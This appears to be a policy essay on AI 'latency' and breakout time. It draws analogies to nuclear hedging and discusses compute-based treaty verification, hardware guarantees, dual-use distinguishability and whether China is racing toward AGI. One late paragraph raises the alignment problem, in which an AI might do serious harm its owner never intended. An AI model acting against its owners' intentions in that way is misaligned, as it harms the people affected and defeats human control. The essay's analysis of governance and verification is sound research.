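Data is a more important part of AI latency than the usual focus on chips suggests. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and public data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and newer model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. A state could improve its data quietly, since cleaning text needs no unusual equipment and looks like ordinary software work.

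People carry the tacit knowledge, and a state that disbanded its teams would lose some of it, as Iraq did after 1991. Scher and colleagues would check for forbidden research through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. This is plausible because one well-placed scientist gave the United States much of the information it needed to act against Taiwan's nuclear program.

Algorithms are the hardest ingredient to observe. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let the nonprofit evaluator METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That reason was legitimate, but a rival government will learn even less about a program that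 admits no outside evaluators.

### A clock that runs during a pause

The economist Li Gan makes the most detailed attempt to turn these components into a breakout time in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Gan imagines two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, that agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months, and asks how long the follower would need to catch up with the paused leader if the follower secretly carried on.

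Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates the engineering of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader:

follower's monthly progress = own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap

At first, diffusion supplies 81 percent of this progress. But as the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy and must rely more on its own, slower research. It therefore needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

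A follower's own research depends on compute. Gan assumes that installed compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, because the agreement stops research but not chip purchases. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause has the same gap to close as on the first day, but its own research is four times as fast at any given level of capability, so it catches up in 5.74 months.

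A shorter catch-up time means that inspectors must find a secret program sooner. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both cooperate, 3.2 if it breaks out and isn't caught in time, and 1.0 if both race. A country that is caught in time ends up racing and gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

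Inspections also cost money. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing and will not spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, 1.5 buys enough monitoring to find a secret program after 18 months on average. Converting Gan's monitoring rates into average detection times gives this table:

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Average detection time needed to deter cheating | Will both countries pay for it? |
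|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 27 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months | No |

The two limits meet at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. After that, neither country would agree to pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, when the remaining pause would be too short for a cheat to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. Even at the original price, it could not start if the follower had as much compute as the leader, because the follower would then catch up in 4.4 months.

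These dates are not forecasts, because the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring price as illustrations. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control.

The standard of deterrence is also low. With a 32 percent chance of detection in time, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. To catch nine attempts in ten, inspectors would need an average detection time of about five months even on the first day, and neither country in this example would pay for that. A government that feared a catastrophe would probably want better odds than Gan's inspectors provide, and would probably also value the agreement at more than 1.5.

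The assumption that being overtaken is decisive is also weak. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits out all 36 months would pass the leader's frozen level, but the leader would still reach the top of the scale first after restarting. A secret advance therefore matters only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, as it could be if the follower used it for an attack.

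The basic mechanism is more convincing than the numbers. If compute grows and the gap to close stays the same, breakout takes less time, even though neither country's best model has changed. The obvious remedy is to limit chips as well, just as the 2015 nuclear deal limited both Iran's centrifuges and its enriched uranium. Gan's model treats compute growth as given, so it cannot show how much this would help.

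### Is compute still a good measure?

Training compute looks like a natural counterpart to separative work, since both are physical effort that an analyst can add up and both need equipment that is hard to hide. But the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in what models can do (Kaplan, 2026). He added that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Outsiders had therefore misjudged the training compute even of a company that sells its models openly and was not trying to disguise what it is.

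In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026), a user of the online forum LessWrong, called the figures really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because unmonitored computers might soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers most of the models and that the largest may have used more. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is also a hundred times larger than Scher and colleagues would allow, so it would still break their rules. The danger lies in later years, as better methods make models trained below the limit more capable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they want to restrict research too.

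How fast the danger grows depends on the yearly gain in efficiency, and estimates of that gain vary widely. Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Patel and Han's two factors multiply to about 44 over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten million times less than 10²⁶. Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones, so small experiments can miss much of the gain.

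The most relevant figure for breakout is how much less compute it takes to match a capability someone has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an expected reduction of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. In a comment on the full version on LessWrong, a reader objected that the result depended mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The objection is a good reason to doubt the central estimate, but it hardly narrows the range.

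An invented example shows what the disagreement does to a breakout estimate. Suppose an agreement forbids a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a state has hidden 10,000 chips. Each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in practice. The cluster would need 289 days today. A year from now, it would need:

| Gain in efficiency over the year | Training time |
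|---|---|
| None | 289 days |
| 2-fold (low end of MIRI's interval) | 145 days |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 48 days |
| 20-fold (MIRI's central estimate) | 14 days |
| 200-fold (high end of MIRI's interval) | 35 hours |

All these times are probably too short, because they assume that the state learns of every improvement and gets the training right on the first attempt. But they vary so widely that two analysts who agreed on the number of hidden chips could disagree about whether other countries would have five months or two weeks to respond.

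Compute still matters. At the same speed, the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored would take about five years to do 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers also need compute to discover better algorithms. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to research labor to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. By that formula, a secret lab with as many researchers as a leading company but a tenth of the compute would make progress about 35 percent as fast. Counting chips is therefore a sensible way to slow a breakout, but it is a poor way to estimate when one would happen.

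An inspector who looked only at training would also miss the capability of a state that downloads an open-weight model, because downloading a model requires no training run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at about four months by two different measures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a data analysis from the research organization Epoch AI, finds a longer lag for hacking and other computer security tasks.

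All these comparisons use models that companies have released. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models, the latest clearly stronger than the company's best released model. The real lag behind the frontier is therefore longer than the published figures, and only the companies know by how much.

### Why the uranium estimate is firmer

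The separative work needed to produce one bomb's worth of uranium is fixed for given enrichment levels of the feed, product and waste, and better centrifuges do not reduce it. In AI, better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability, and a state that discovers them does not need to build or buy anything that others could photograph.

The endpoint for measuring AI latency is also unclear. Nuclear analysts disagree about whether to measure the time to the material, the device or the test, but they can describe each of these exactly. AI has no equivalent of the "significant quantity" of nuclear material. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits partly in terms of perplexity, which measures how well a newly trained model predicts text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes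 a comment that this is much better than compute alone because it captures gains in efficiency. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Two models with the same perplexity can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

A state's breakout time would also vary widely with how it got the model it needed. It could train one from scratch, improve one it already held legally, or steal one. Stealing the model's weights would cut the breakout time to almost nothing, provided the state had enough chips to run the model. A nuclear program that stole enriched uranium would also save a lot of time, but it would still have to build the bomb.

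Better reporting would narrow some of these uncertainties. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies disclose how much of their research is done by AI, how well they oversee it, and how they divide their compute. Governments could use such figures to estimate how quickly a cooperative company might advance if an agreement collapsed. For a secret program, they would have to count chips and guess how efficient its algorithms are. Even a correct estimate would not establish whether outsiders could distinguish the program's forbidden work from civilian work.

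## Can outsiders tell an ambiguous AI program from a civilian one?

Inspectors looking for a forbidden AI program might not recognize it if they saw it. The access they would need could also expose secrets that have nothing to do with the program. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that these two problems make some technologies harder than others to control by agreement, though politics and the balance of power matter too.

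### Detection and disclosure

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military or forbidden use from its civilian use. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe judge it by whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether engineers develop them by different routes, whether governments deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. The harder it is to tell the uses apart, the more monitoring an agreement needs.

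Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in the civilian economy and in military organizations, and it determines how much monitoring would reveal. An inspector at an enrichment plant learns little beyond the country's nuclear industry, while one at a drone factory might learn about power systems that the country also uses in many other products and weapons.

An agreement is possible only if one side needs no more monitoring than the other will accept. Low distinguishability increases the monitoring needed, and high integration reduces how much a government will accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

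They tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, from firearms to cyber weapons, and split some of them into periods to make 29 cases. By their count, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, and five are neutral. They scored both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, so the record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only five cases fall in the dead zone, and for one of those, motor vehicles, they record no attempt at an agreement.

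### Missiles, enrichment and biotechnology

| Technology | Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | Integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets before 1970 | With difficulty | Low | Talks failed |
| Long-range rockets since 1970 | Easily | Low | Limits on missiles |
| Making fissile material | With difficulty | Low | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | With difficulty | Low in the military, high in industry | A ban without inspections |
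| AI (a forecast) | With difficulty | High in both | None so far |

Rockets are the best evidence that distinguishability matters, because their distinguishability changed while integration stayed low. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the Soviets used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and space flights. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, Soviet missiles were in underground silos, while larger rockets carried payloads into space from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Politics had also changed because the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear forces, but that does not explain why the Americans dropped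 their demand for inspections.

Enrichment is as ambiguous as the early rockets were, since one plant can make both reactor fuel and bomb material. Governments still accepted inspections because the inspectors would see little beyond the nuclear industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but their concern was limited to nuclear technology. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow check that West Germany was not building a bomb.

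Biotechnology is harder to inspect because it is so common in industry. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an article on AI and arms control, that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no standing system of inspections, which Daley also attributes to disputes over trade secrets, export controls and biodefense (defensive research on biological weapons).

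The theory does not fully explain the biological case. Vaynman and Volpe rate both biological and chemical technology as hard to distinguish by military or civilian use, rare in the armed forces and widespread in industry, but they place chemical technology outside the dead zone. Governments agreed on an intrusive inspection system for chemical weapons in 1993, after chemical companies pressed for limits to protect their trade secrets. Widespread civilian use therefore does not rule out inspections.

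### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to score badly on both dimensions. They think military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, with any difference hidden in the code. They also expect governments to refuse to show the code because it could reveal so much about their other weapons and industries. CISAC's *Dual Use Deception* (2024), the Stanford research center's announcement of a talk by the two, also places AI foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) in the dead zone.

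In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) reaches a similar view by tracing such a model from its inputs to its use. The same data, algorithms and chips can serve civilian or military purposes, and a finished model that answers customers' questions can also help analyze intelligence. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, considers compute the most promising way to tell civilian and military uses apart, though a computing cluster that models the climate can also run military simulations.

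This placement is a plausible forecast, not a result of Vaynman and Volpe's study. They excluded technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity, and AI is mostly that kind of technology. The closest precedent in their data is probably the failed effort to ban anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed to verify a ban could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information.

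### What Iran's case had that AI lacks

Iran's enrichment was ambiguous, but the IAEA at least knew what to ask about, because weaponization involves activities that few civilian projects need, such as work on explosively driven neutron sources.

AI development has no comparable final stage. The training that makes a model better at writing software also makes it better at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A user can then cause harm by giving the model a different task, without first building it into a device. Some later steps, such as connecting a model to a targeting system, are plainly military, but they come after the powerful model has been built and may involve only ordinary computers.

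Inspectors also have no equivalent of a radiation detector for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors checked compliance with a treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside but carried different warheads, so inspectors measured the neutrons they gave off. Researchers are studying the internal workings of AI models to work out what the models can do, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

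### The model with its hacking lessons removed

A Chinese company's attempt to make a model worse at hacking shows how hard it is to separate a dangerous ability from ordinary ones. In October 2026 Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, introduced the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. To limit misuse, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

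| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Even with the cuts, the released model was far better at hacking than its predecessor. It scored nearly 48 points higher, which is about five-sixths of the roughly 57 points it would have gained without them. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent.

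Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* suggests why. The new model is Kimi K3 with much more compute spent on the later stages of training, where it practiced tasks from hundreds of fields, including programming. Hacking draws heavily on programming, so the model probably improved at both. Kimi K3 may also have learned about hacking in its original training, and later cuts would not undo that. The scores do not show how much each factor contributed.

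If Moonshot made the cuts thoroughly, an inspector who read everything used in this later training would find no lessons in hacking and could fairly conclude that the company had not set out to teach it. That would be correct, but an inspector who also concluded that the model couldn't hack would be badly wrong. A government that wanted a hacking model could also train a model to program very well and have almost nothing incriminating in its data.

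Testing the model itself works better. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes tested the predecessor on 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models but set a record among open-weight models, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Such a test can show what a model can do without anyone having to guess why its developer built it. But the institutes need access to the model, which a secret program would not give them.

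### Defensive research

The British and American institutes study attacks to prevent them, but their work produces some of the knowledge an attacker needs, just as Sweden's protection research produced some of the knowledge needed to build a bomb. Evaluators have to find out the most a model can do, so they learn how to get its best performance. If a test automatically scores whether an attack worked, developers can also use it to train a model to attack.

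Moonshot's safety measure has the same drawback. The company knows how much the cuts reduced the score because it also made a version without them, which is better at hacking than the model it released. Comparing the two is a good reason to have made that version, and there is no public sign of any other purpose. But an outsider could not tell whether a company was keeping such a model for comparison or in reserve.

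The most useful evidence is what researchers do with their findings. A laboratory that reports a software flaw to the people who can fix it gives up much of its chance to exploit that flaw. Such reporting is better evidence of a defensive purpose than a mission statement, although a laboratory could report some flaws and keep others secret.

### Better monitoring can reveal more secrets

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare every training run above a certain size and to let a joint body monitor it. To check the size of a run, the monitors might ask how many chips a data center has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where it does national-security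 work and how a leading company trains its models.

AI makes this problem worse because it can extract more from the same records. Monitors could use a series of harmless-looking reports to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if they combined the reports with satellite images and hiring data. They could also store the records until better software was available, so a government deciding what to hand over would have to consider what a rival might learn from it years later.

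Daley expects these fears to reinforce each other. A government that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. Something similar happened in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

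The loop is a real risk, but it is not inevitable. Chemical weapons inspections continued despite similar worries about trade secrets, and better analysis of satellite images can reduce the need to enter buildings. Nobody has run an inspection system for AI, so it is impossible to say which effect would be larger. Daley also assumes that both governments want advance warning of each other's progress. A country that expected a permanent advantage from being first would have little reason to agree.

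Daley still thinks large training runs are worth monitoring for now, because they need so many chips, so much power and so much coordination that they leave evidence before the model is finished. Monitors need that early evidence because they can no longer prevent a run if they discover it after someone has trained and copied the model. He does not expect this method to work forever, because training keeps getting more efficient and some models gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run.

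### Checking what the chips did

Supporters of verification can reasonably reply to both Daley and the dead-zone theory that inspectors do not need to know what a program is for. An agreement could require data centers to keep records that are hard to alter, and chips could use cryptography to prove how they had been used without revealing the model or its data. Inspectors would learn whether a run had stayed below the agreed limit and, ideally, nothing else.

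Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic because military and civilian AI look alike, but a limit on the size of training runs would apply to both. Inspectors would only have to tell a large run from a small one, which is much easier than telling a military program from a civilian one. Section T of the Iran deal worked in a similar way when it required permission for certain explosive systems, whatever Iran wanted them for.

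Verification technology is not ready to support an agreement between rivals. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced how much information leaks during six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that such methods would withstand a hostile government. They would also cover only the chips that monitors know about. The checks would not identify a hedger, because a state can obey every rule while preparing to leave the agreement.

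Vaynman and Volpe prefer rules about behavior to limits on capability. Under such rules, other countries would respond to what a state does with AI, such as attacking a power grid, without having to inspect its models. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that this allows a response only after the damage is done. That may be acceptable for many cyberattacks, but it is a poor plan for a system that could cause a catastrophe the first time it is used.

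### Is China racing toward AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a common American argument that the United States cannot slow down because China will not. This argument depends partly on whether China's government is trying to build AGI, and specialists disagree about that.

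Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a congressional committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to spread AI through the economy. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, calls AGI a top-priority project of the Communist Party's technology planners. Much of the public evidence fits either view:

| Fact | If the government mainly wants adoption | If it is racing to AGI |
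|---|---|---|
| The national AI plan of 2017 | A program to put AI into factories, hospitals and public services | An announcement that China intends to build broadly capable AI |
| Heavy support for robotics | A way to use China's strength in manufacturing | Another route to AGI, through learning in the physical world |
| Efforts to get more out of scarce chips | A way to make AI cheap enough to use everywhere | A way to keep up despite American export controls |
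| State backing for an AGI institute in Beijing | One of many bets on technology | A sign of the government's real priority |

Chan reads the 2017 plan the first way, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reads it the second way. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring robotics as an alternative path to AGI.

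The newest evidence is also ambiguous. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The warning could mean that Chinese leaders want to avoid a system that could cause one, or that they now think someone can build such a system. The journal did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take the warning as only the journal's own view.

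Facts that are about equally likely under either view should hardly change anyone's estimate. Some of the disagreement also comes from treating "China" as a single actor. Several Chinese companies openly want AGI, and a leaked transcript from May 2026 shows that DeepSeek's founder is committed to building it. The evidence that the government has put AGI ahead of its other aims is much weaker. Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) notes that China had not made AGI an official national goal, although the Politburo discussed it in 2023.

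Outsiders also can't tell from spending alone whether a country is racing to develop AI. Chan contrasts the $53 billion that Alibaba plans to invest in AI over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned for 2026 alone. The gap is a strong reason to doubt that China is ahead, but a country can be short of chips and money and still be racing.

A more telling sign would be the government taking scarce chips from ordinary users and giving them to a single enormous training run. A government that mainly wanted adoption would have little reason to do that. But outsiders might struggle to see it happen. According to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, China is building a national network to pool its computing power and send work to wherever there is capacity. Such a network could help thousands of factories share chips, or help the government concentrate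 them on one model.

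## Is AI latency a coherent strategy?

A government that can quickly move its chips from thousands of ordinary users to a single training run has an option, whether or not it planned one. That option can support a strategy only if the government benefits from leaving it unused and rivals are willing to leave it alone in the meantime. AI latency meets these conditions fairly easily as a fallback, but then it has little in common with nuclear hedging. It can't yet work as a way of waiting just short of building a forbidden AI system, because no agreement forbids one. A treaty would solve only part of the problem.

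### What hedging needs

The nuclear cases suggest five conditions, each of which held in some places and failed in others:

| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| There is a recognizable line to stop short of | American aid law drew the line at possessing a device, and Pakistan kept its aid for years by staying officially below it | Obama drew the line for Iran at a weapon, and Netanyahu drew it at the capability to make one |
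| The option keeps its value at a bearable cost | Japan's plutonium will last for decades | Sweden's civilian program stopped supplying what a bomb needed |
| Stopping short brings a benefit | Iran won sanctions relief in 2015 | Iran moved closer to a bomb after 2018 and got no new deal |
| Others believe the state will not cross the line if they leave it alone | Japan, which accepts inspections | Iran in 2025, when its scientists were reportedly studying a crude device |
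| Rivals can tell roughly where the state stands | Iran under the 2015 deal, when inspectors counted its centrifuges | Iraq in 2003, which no longer had a nuclear program |

These conditions are based on the experience of a handful of countries, and a lucky state might hedge successfully while missing one of them. But by 2025 Iran failed to meet most of them, and Israel and the United States bombed it that year.

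### The fallback

The fallback proposed for Europe only has to stay good enough and be worth paying for before a crisis. It doesn't require a threshold to stop short of, or a promise. Ward-Jackson and McBride argue that the investment would be useful even without an emergency, because the engineers who would adapt models in one would do ordinary commercial work in the meantime.

Sweden's weapons option rested on the same idea, and it lapsed when the civilian industry found cheaper American fuel. A European fallback could lapse the same way if companies prefer foreign models and stop employing people who can build their own. Governments would then have to pay for the capability for its own sake, which Sweden's government declined to do in 1966.

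The fallback is sensible insurance. Ward-Jackson and McBride also expect it to deter, but it could do so only for tasks that the weaker model can handle. A model a few months behind the best would probably be fine for processing tax returns, but much less so for defending a power grid against hackers who use the best one.

### The missing line

In 1949, British and American weather aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test, but some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe it. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that there will probably be no similar way to detect superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work). People might agree only gradually that someone had built it.

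A state cannot deliberately stop just short of superintelligence if nobody can locate the threshold, and there may not be one. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that superintelligence has no discrete threshold at which arriving a week early brings supremacy. Supremacy depends on the gap between one country's AI and another's.

A treaty could still set a limit. Finke assumes a cap on the compute used in a training run, which governments could at least define exactly. But because training methods keep improving, a fixed cap would let every member move closer to the dangerous system without breaking a rule, a weakness that Iran's enrichment limit did not have.

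Governments could tighten the cap as methods improve. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that any technical threshold for deciding which chips to control will be imperfect, and they want governments to monitor and renegotiate it. That is reasonable. But a hedger that had settled just below the old limit would have the most to lose from a stricter one and would probably try to block it.

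The treaty would also need a way to end, since a permanent cap would give up many of AI's benefits. The arms control and environmental agreements that Finke compares mainly cover a single member leaving, and none specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty. Finke warns that if AI companies were confident a cap would expire on a known date, they could spend the time before it preparing to speed up. A country preparing for a lawful expiry would look much like one preparing to break out, so a fixed end date would turn every member into something like a hedger.

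Finke recommends that the limit last for a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for developing AI safely, so the limit would not simply lapse. Members could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

### Is it worth stopping short?

Chips and skills lose value while rivals advance, so keeping an AI option open takes constant spending, which a store of plutonium does not need. During a pause in AI development, the option would instead gain value, because in Gan's model a breakout gets faster the longer the pause lasts. But the hedger's rivals would then have less and less time to respond, and so less reason to tolerate the option.

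A bigger difference is how much a state can do while staying below the threshold. Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium gave it no weapon, but an AI model just under a legal limit could write software, look for flaws in other countries' networks and help design its successor. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) identifies this as a basic difference, since AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is a general-purpose technology.

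This makes stopping short easier for the hedger, which already has much of the power it wants. But its rivals have little reason to reward it for stopping. Washington gave Iran sanctions relief because limits on its nuclear program put a bomb further away. Washington would gain much less safety from a state that promised not to build the next model while fully using the current one for military purposes.

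Stopping short could also be disastrous if a brief lead in AI is decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country that fully automated AI research could scale it up and quickly reach superintelligence, leaving its rivals far behind. It might then develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and perhaps even undermine nuclear deterrence.

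There are good reasons to doubt that AI could give one country a decisive advantage. The United States and China are probably only months apart, as Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a country's whole nuclear arsenal before that country could respond. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from getting them. That precedent may not apply to AI, because a bomb could not help its owner invent the next weapon, as AI might.

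Simple arithmetic shows what a hedger is betting on. If a rival secretly breaks out and the hedger responds as soon as it notices:

rival's lead = time taken to notice + hedger's breakout time − rival's breakout time

Suppose a rival needs four months to build an advanced AI system, and a hedging state notices two months after the rival starts, then needs five months to build its own. The rival finishes three months ahead. If that lead is too short to turn into lasting dominance, the hedger has avoided an expensive and dangerous race and lost little by waiting. If it is long enough, the hedger should not have waited. When both sides need the same time to build, the rival's lead equals the time the hedger takes to notice, so the hedge depends on how quickly the state's intelligence detects rival programs.

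Nobody knows how long a lead in AI would have to be to be decisive. A government that thought weeks might be enough would find it very hard not to act.

### A promise about something that can be copied

Volpe's theory requires a hedger to make a believable promise as well as a threat. In 2015, Iran could support its promise by shipping uranium abroad, where Iran could no longer use it, but a government that deleted a model's weights could not prove that it had kept no copy.

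Aarne and Petrie propose a partial solution. A processor built into each AI chip's secure casing would let others verify what the chip had done and what it would do. A government could then bind its data centers in advance to stay within a limit, which is a much stronger commitment than a promise. Rivals would have to trust the device, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that the rivals design it together. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed.

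Aarne and Petrie would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a cheater slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this check would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one, but the chance falls to 0.1 percent for a single device. That is adequate for preventing a large secret training run, which needs thousands of chips, but much less reassuring about theft, since they note that one compromised device might be enough to get a powerful model out. Their plan includes other safeguards, but hardware can do more to support a promise not to train a model than a promise not to keep one.

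Rivals would also need to know roughly how far along the hedger was. Large training runs are hard to hide, but other signs of progress are harder to observe. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, partly because the company had used better methods and needed fewer resources. DeepSeek was not trying to hide its capability, since it released the model.

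### Is opacity a better fit?

The present state of AI may be closer to Israel's hidden, finished weapon than to Japan's unused option to build one. Opacity requires only something that outsiders cannot see, not a threshold to stop short of. Leading AI companies have such things, including Anthropic's stronger unreleased models and Moonshot's uncut version of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

So far, though, this is closer to ordinary commercial secrecy. Both companies disclosed that the models existed, whereas Israel has never acknowledged its bombs. The companies also have no powerful ally to protect them from questions, and journalists face no taboo against asking. A government that took over such a model and refused to discuss it would be much closer to Israel's position.

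A state rumored to have a powerful AI model would find that ambiguity hard to exploit. Israel's silence can deter because nearly everyone believes the bombs exist and knows what a bomb does. Rivals would have a less clear idea of the threat from a rumored model, so they might ignore it or assume the worst. A bomb can also deter while in storage, but a model is of little use until someone runs it, and heavy use would eventually leave evidence, such as unusually skilled cyberattacks or suspiciously fast research.

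Keeping the secret would also be harder. The Modern War Institute contrasts the first bomb designers, whom governments isolated, with today's AI, where private companies lead the work and publish some of it. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI labs "remarkably lax". A government could still be hiding a model from its own voters after a rival's spies had copied it.

Because companies hold the models, a state may not act as a single decision-maker. A president might sincerely promise restraint while a company continued training, and a rival that detected the work would have to guess who had decided on it. The French case was a less extreme version of this problem, in which officials moved towards a bomb that ministers had not approved. Delaney treats the United States as a single decision-maker for simplicity, but acknowledges that many independent companies make the key choices.

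The Modern War Institute points to a further difference, the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of keeping an AI system's aims compatible with its owner's. An Egyptian president had to ask whether Israel would ever use its bomb. The neighbor of an AI power would have to ask whether the owner would use its AI, and also whether the AI might do serious harm that the owner never intended, which even perfect knowledge of the owner's intentions would not settle.

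### Mutual assured AI malfunction

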